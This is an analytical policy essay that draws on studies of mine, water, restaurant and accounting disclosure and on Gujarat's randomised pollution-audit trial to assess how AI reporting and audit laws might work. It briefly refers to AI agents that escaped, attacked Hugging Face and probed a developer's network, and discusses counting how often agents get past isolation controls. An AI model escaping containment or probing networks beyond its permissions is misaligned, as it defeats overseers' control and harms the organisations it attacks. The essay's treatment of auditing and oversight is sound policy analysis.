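The challenge does not show that grades had no effect. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues warned that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, and that a sound study might miss even a substantial benefit. They also did not dispute the original findings that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study of hygiene scores on the review site Yelp, found that posting the scores reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to others.

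Customers and restaurants therefore probably acted on the information, but it is uncertain whether fewer people fell ill as a result. Similarly, fuller safety frameworks or better scores for frontier AI would not by themselves show that a reporting law had reduced the danger.

### Public pressure and regulators' own use of reports

Most of this evidence concerns information that reached the public. In several cases the government already had the information, so the studies measured the added effect of making it public.

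| Disclosure | Who probably acted on it | What officials had already |
|---|---|---|
| Mine safety | Investors and managers | The citations, which federal inspectors had written |
| Drinking water | Utility managers, and perhaps customers | Records of violations |
| UK carbon emissions | Investors, competitors and managers | Emissions data for large sites in the EU's carbon market |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Journalists, with the effect on factories uncertain | No comparable national record |
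| Surgery report cards | Hospitals and surgeons | Hospitals' data on patients |
| Restaurant grades | Customers and restaurant owners | Inspectors' hygiene scores |

In the mining study, inspectors knew about every citation before 2010 and could already fine the companies, so the 13 per cent fall in injuries was an additional effect of telling investors. The study therefore doesn't show how much safer mines would be if inspectors learned something new. The EU's Model Reports and California's summaries of internal use, by contrast, give officials information that the public doesn't receive.

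Disclosure laws often rely on public pressure by design. According to the introductory note to Bennear and Olmstead's *Information disclosure and drinking water quality*, environmental disclosure programmes mainly aim to improve performance without placing a large administrative burden on the federal government. Confidential reports on AI cannot avoid that burden, because officials would have to do the work that investors and customers did in the other cases.

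Publishing results can also make regulators less effective. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious flaws in how grading worked. In New York, inspectors varied so much that the grades were unreliable, and the grading system distorted how officials used their enforcement resources. A government that published ratings of AI developers could face similar problems if disputes over scores left its specialists less time to look for new dangers.

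#### Illness reports and the egg producers

In the salmonella outbreak, officials used mandatory reports themselves. California requires doctors and laboratories to report certain illnesses to local health departments. According to Ho and colleagues, officials in five Southern California counties reported that illnesses linked to contaminated eggs had risen by 700 to 1,782 per cent over six years. The counties jointly warned the public about raw eggs. Investigators traced much of the outbreak to one large egg ranch, and egg producers introduced testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures.

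Salmonella cases in Los Angeles County then fell from 25.2 per 100,000 people in 1994 to 11.8 in 1999. Ho and colleagues think the egg safety programme probably contributed substantially. But they did not measure the effect of the reporting duty, and the outbreak might have faded without it. Egg producers also had their own reason to act, since the outbreak threatened their sales.

The case still shows how reports can help when officials have a way to respond. Because doctors and laboratories were reporting the same illnesses, officials could see a pattern that no single doctor would have noticed. Ho and colleagues later used the same records to re-examine the claim about restaurant grades. Near-miss reports in aviation reveal hazards in a similar way.

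Doctors and laboratories reported the illnesses caused by eggs, so the egg producers did not have to admit to them. Frontier AI has few such independent sources. Organisations that an AI agent attacks, such as Hugging Face, and cloud companies that notice unusual activity on their machines could report incidents that a developer missed or preferred not to mention.

### How much of this carries over to frontier AI

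Investors may put less pressure on AI developers than they did on mine owners. Christensen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to private companies, which have no public share price to protect. In their study, share prices generally reacted more strongly when the company's main business was mining. Investors in a diversified company such as Google might pay little attention to one AI incident, just as investors in Berkshire Hathaway might overlook one mine.

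A diner who chooses a cleaner restaurant lowers their own risk of food poisoning, whereas a company that buys a safer AI model pays any extra cost itself but mostly protects strangers from a catastrophe. Large customers could still demand better safeguards, especially if they feared being blamed for an incident.

The effect on managers seems more likely to carry over, even if reports are confidential. At OpenAI, the executives responsible for incident response did not recognise the danger despite early evidence about the escaped agents. Requiring a senior executive to sign a quarterly list of incidents could make such warnings less likely to stay with a single team. The mining study is consistent with this but can't separate the effect of the executive's signature from that of publication.

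#### Too few cases to measure the effect

Researchers will find it much harder to measure the effects of an AI reporting law. The mining study covered thousands of mines, while the EU's AI Office identified only about ten developers of the most advanced models. Suppose those ten developers together had 20 serious, unrelated incidents a year, and a law reduced that number by 13 per cent, the same proportion as in the mining study. Researchers would need roughly 21 years of records from before the law and 21 from after it to distinguish the fall from chance.

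The problem is worse for catastrophes. Even food poisoning in Los Angeles, where salmonella alone caused an average of 213 hospital admissions a year, was too irregular to give a reliable answer. If a law is meant to prevent an event that has never happened, researchers cannot judge the law by counting how often the event occurs. They would have to count near misses instead, and those counts may rise at first because developers are looking harder for them.

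There is also no good comparison group. Nearly every frontier developer falls under the California or EU rules, and a company that changes its practices for one government will probably use the new practices everywhere. Developers just below the computing threshold would be an imperfect comparison group because they have different models and fewer staff. Comparing states would not help much because the same few companies operate in all of them.

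#### Measures that change and records that do not exist

Mine injury figures from 2002 and 2013 can be compared because an injury that kept a miner off work for a week meant much the same in both years. Researchers replace AI tests in far less than eleven years, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index changed most of its indicators between its last two editions. If a government changed its questions that often, it could not tell whether developers had improved or the questions had become easier.

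A government could keep a small set of measures that do not depend on how hard a test is, such as the number of days between an incident and its discovery, the number of times an agent got past a control meant to isolate it, and the share of serious weaknesses that a developer fixed within 30 days. The definitions would need to stay the same for several years, even if the government also asked new questions about the latest models.

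A government should collect past data before changing the reporting rules. The Toxics Release Inventory shows how hard it is to judge a policy when the records start with the policy. AI developers can still recover some of their history. OpenAI reviewed millions of its models' past runs after the Hugging Face breach, so other developers with similar logs could count earlier escapes using the new definitions. They would have to preserve those logs, and an outside auditor would need to check the search, because a developer could exaggerate its later improvement by finding more past incidents.

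Regulators could test whether reports help them without waiting for a catastrophe. The AI Office, for example, could give one group of analysts standardised reports and another group the same developers' ordinary system cards and safety frameworks. Each group would decide which safeguards to inspect first, and inspectors would then check all of them. If the analysts with standardised reports found more of the serious weaknesses, the Office would have direct evidence that a common format helped officials. None of the studies of mines, water, emissions, surgery or restaurants provides such evidence.

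## Whether common standards work without enforcement

Company accounts are the largest test so far of what a common reporting format can achieve. In the 2000s many countries replaced their own accounting rules with International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a single set of rules for reporting profits, assets and debts. In principle, investors could then compare a German company with a French one without learning how the two countries' rules differed. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide a contrast, because a common form was already in use and researchers changed only how the auditors were hired, paid and checked.

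### One rulebook for many countries

Early results for IFRS were encouraging. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World*, a 2008 study of 26 countries, found that market liquidity, meaning how cheaply and easily investors can trade shares, rose on average when the rules became mandatory. One measure of liquidity is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share. Dealers widen the gap when they fear that the other side knows something that isn't in the accounts, so better accounts should narrow it.

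However, European governments changed much more than their accounting rules in those years. The regulation that introduced IFRS in the European Union from 2005 also required member states to make sure companies complied, and many strengthened their supervision at the same time. A timeline by the economist Christian Leuz (2015) shows that five other EU laws on financial markets arrived between 2004 and 2008, including one on market abuse and one on takeovers. Leuz argues that more studies do not solve this problem. They can all make the same mistake of crediting the new accounting rules with the effects of other changes made around 2005.

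### Separating the rulebook from the supervisor

Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, tried to work out whether IFRS or stronger enforcement had mattered. They asked securities regulators, accountants at PwC and academics whether and when 56 countries had substantially strengthened the enforcement of reporting rules between 2001 and 2009. Typical changes were creating a supervisory agency or starting to review companies' accounts without waiting for a complaint. They tracked liquidity every quarter. Because companies' financial years end at different times, companies in the same country started using IFRS in different quarters, while a new market law applied to all of them at once. This difference in timing let the researchers separate the effect of IFRS from the effect of other legal changes.

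| Countries | New rulebook | Stronger enforcement | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, UK | Yes | At the same time | Rose by 18 to 23% |
| Other European countries | Yes | Not at the same time | No consistent gain |
| Adopters outside Europe | Yes | Not at the same time | Almost no change |
| Sweden, Hong Kong, Turkey | Yes | Some time later | Rose when enforcement changed |
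| Japan | No | In 2005 | Rose when enforcement changed |

In the first group, the gain saved investors an average of $350,000 to $1.5 million a year in trading costs per company. The median savings were $110,000 to $290,000.

Good existing courts and regulators alone probably don't explain why these five countries gained from the new rulebook. Christensen and colleagues looked at other countries with equally strong institutions that had adopted IFRS without changing enforcement. Most estimates for these countries showed no statistically significant gain, and all were well below the gain in the five.

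#### Did comparability help by itself?

Some companies had used IFRS by choice before it became mandatory. The mandate barely changed their own accounts, but it brought many of their competitors under the same rules. If easier comparison was valuable in itself, these companies should have gained wherever IFRS became mandatory. They gained only in the EU countries that strengthened enforcement at the same time, so Christensen and colleagues doubted that comparability had brought widespread benefits.

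Other researchers are more positive. *IFRS Adoption and Stock Price Informativeness* (2012) cites studies that credit the standards with making companies easier to compare across markets, which helps investors put money where it is most productive. Christensen and colleagues themselves cite evidence that share prices rose unusually on important news in the run-up to adoption, so investors evidently expected to benefit. But they were reacting before companies had published the new accounts, and they may also have expected tougher supervision. The UK's carbon reporting law is a better example of comparison having an effect, though the law's effects also cannot be credited to the common format alone.

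In the most direct published challenge, *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, Barth and Israeli (2013) interpret the same evidence as pointing to both the enforcement changes and the adoption of IFRS. The data allow this interpretation because the five countries with the largest gains adopted IFRS and changed enforcement at the same time, so no calculation can fully separate the two effects. An average can also hide gains for some companies. In *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024) reopened the question on the grounds that companies whose shares rarely trade may have had the most to gain from comparable accounts.

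Christensen and colleagues accept that enforcement might need good standards to work, and that other reforms, such as new rules for auditors, might explain part of the effect. Their conclusion that IFRS was unlikely to be an important cause still seems the best reading, mainly because of the evidence from Japan and from companies that had switched to IFRS early.

#### What this means for a new standard

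Countries that adopted IFRS already had detailed accounting rules, so the studies measure the effect of replacing one set of rules with another. Japan's supervisors also had national rules to enforce. Frontier AI has much less to build on, so a first common standard could add more than IFRS did. The accounting evidence suggests that adopting a common form without changing how reports are checked may achieve very little, though it does not suggest that a government could enforce reporting without defining what a good report is. The G7 questionnaire has this weakness because OECD staff check that a company has answered every question, but not that the answers are true.

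The EU unintentionally created a small test of this question, because companies that signed its Code of Practice had a common format for about a year before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The Office could compare Model Reports from before and after that date, for example by counting how many gave full test conditions. As in the accounting research, the effect of enforcement would be hard to isolate, because the Hugging Face breach became public two weeks before the powers began and might have made companies more careful anyway.

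### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to file an environmental audit every year. Ordinarily, the plant chose and paid its auditor, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report in a fixed format to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

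The system's rules required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for filing inaccurate reports. Even so, it considered the audits too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review. Prices were another warning sign, since plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out.

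Duflo and colleagues sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73 per cent were in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found only 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. A figure just under the limit was convenient for an auditor to invent because it cleared the plant without looking suspiciously low.

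#### What the experiment changed

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and included 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, it was the first randomised trial of an environmental regulation. Half of the plants kept the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

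- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit;
- engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

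False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent under the new rules. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported higher pollution at plants with the new rules than at plants with the old ones, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting remained. Under the new rules, auditors still placed 39 per cent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' measurements.

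The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few control plants had extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14.

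The dirtiest plants had good reason to act first, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants. More truthful audits would probably have had less effect if the agency receiving them had never punished anyone.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They do have evidence that paying for accuracy helped, because the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still report inaccurately, and repeat checks are less effective if plants can still reward lenient auditors with more business. The package does not appear to have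 persuaded more plants to submit audits. In both groups, roughly 30 per cent of plants filed no report in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it.

### Who chooses, pays and checks AI auditors

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in other industries, but the AI audits that American legislators have designed involve the same conflict of interest they studied. The table compares the Gujarat systems with the yearly audits in Illinois's law and the proposed FRONTIER Act, and with the licensed verifiers that the federal bill would require for the largest developers.

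| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Repeat checks | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary | The plant | The plant | None built in | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, reformed | Researchers, at random | A central fund | 20% of readings | The plant and the regulator |
| Illinois audit | The developer | The developer | None specified | The developer, which sends officials a redacted copy |
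| FRONTIER Act audit | The developer | The developer | None specified | The developer, which sends officials a redacted copy |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | Presumably the developer | If the Under Secretary orders one | The government and the developer at the same time |

The two yearly audits resemble Gujarat's ordinary system more than the reformed one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says that each large developer must hire its own auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, adds some protection by barring the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and barring fees that depend on the result. The federal bill uses almost the same words.

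These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a good report, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again next year. That temptation could be stronger than it was in Gujarat, because only a few companies are large enough to need an audit and losing one client could cost an auditor much of its income. A state agency could remove the temptation by choosing the auditor at random from a list of qualified firms and paying it from a fund that developers finance. Even a list of three firms would take the choice away from the developer. The agency would have to exclude firms that sell other services to the developer being audited.

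Officials could also learn from the price of an audit. If an auditor's whole fee is less than the cost of the computing needed to rerun a developer's tests, the auditor cannot have rerun them. Officials could ask auditors to state their fee and hours worked in each report, which neither audit provision requires.

#### Measuring some results again

The federal bill comes closest to Gujarat's repeat checks. According to the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary could at any time order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. A different licensed verifier could apparently carry it out. But the bill leaves these orders to the Under Secretary's discretion, and a verifier that expects them to be rare has little reason to fear them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's office in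 a single line of its definitions but assigns it most of the work, so orders might well be rare.

Randomly rerunning a fixed share of tests would be a stronger deterrent, because auditors would not know in advance which results would be checked. Suppose an auditor confirms 200 of a developer's test results and a second team reruns 40 of them, the same 20 per cent as in Gujarat. If the auditor had falsified five results, the second team would have about a 68 per cent chance of rerunning at least one of them. If it had falsified ten, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

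Under the federal bill, a careless verifier mainly risks losing its licence, but catastrophes are rare, so it could work for years before one exposed it. Repeat checks would reveal bad work within weeks, and the government could base bonuses or future assignments on the results.

#### Who sees the result

Under the Illinois bill, the developer receives the audit report first and then has 30 days to publish a summary and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials who ask for the report also receive it with redactions. An auditor may soften the report, knowing that the client will read it first and decide what officials can see. The federal verifiers would be in a better position, because officials would receive their reports directly and could ask for the supporting material. Legislators could extend that arrangement to the yearly audits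 without giving the public any more confidential information. The federal bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

### What auditors can check before the tests are settled

Engineers in Gujarat could repeat a reading because everyone agreed on how to measure particles in a chimney and the law set a limit. Nobody has an equivalent way to measure the danger of an AI model. Tests miss important capabilities, and researchers disagree about what a given score means. Without an accepted measure, an auditor might endorse the developer's judgement and make it look more reliable than it is.

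The legislation reflects the problem. The Illinois bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the field has barely begun to develop any for frontier model safety. The federal bill lets each verifier choose its benchmarks, but would revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

However, much of what developers report is a matter of record, and an auditor can check it without knowing how dangerous the model is. Brundage and colleagues call this verification, as opposed to evaluation.

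| What a developer might claim | What an auditor could compare it with | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| It tested the model for hacking ability before release | Dated test logs | Whether the tests could detect the ability |
| It allowed ten attempts at each question | The model's raw answers | Whether a hundred attempts would have succeeded |
| It reported an incident within 72 hours of discovery | Internal alerts and messages | Whether it missed other incidents |
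| Only staff who need the model's weights can reach them | Access lists and login records | Whether a skilled thief could get in |

Even without a theory of AI risk, an auditor who read OpenAI's internal alerts for June 2026 would have found agents probing the company's network and could have asked why the test continued. The missing risk tiers for OpenAI's later models would have been even easier to find. In Gujarat, too, the main problem was that auditors were inventing figures, which better instruments would not have prevented.

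Uncertain measurements need not prevent repeat checks either. Pollution varies from day to day, so the engineers' readings would not have matched even an honest auditor's exactly. But honest errors fall on both sides of the truth, while the auditors' figures were too low on average. AI test scores also vary between runs, and a regulator could look for the same pattern. If a second team used the same model, tools and number of attempts and kept finding higher scores for dangerous abilities, officials would have good reason to question the first set.

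This answers only part of the objection, because a second team can rerun a badly designed biology test and get the same misleading score, and a company can keep accurate records of tests that were too easy. Gujarat's regulator could act on accurate readings because it could compare them with a legal limit, whereas AI developers mostly write their own limits. To keep officials from mistaking good record-keeping for safety, AI auditors should report which claims they checked against records, which results someone reproduced and which judgements about risk nobody has tested.

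Waiting for better tests before starting audits would also delay the tests themselves. When two competent teams follow the same written instructions and get very different scores, the instructions are probably too loose to put into a rule. A regulator that collected such cases for a year or two would know much better which tests were ready for a common standard.
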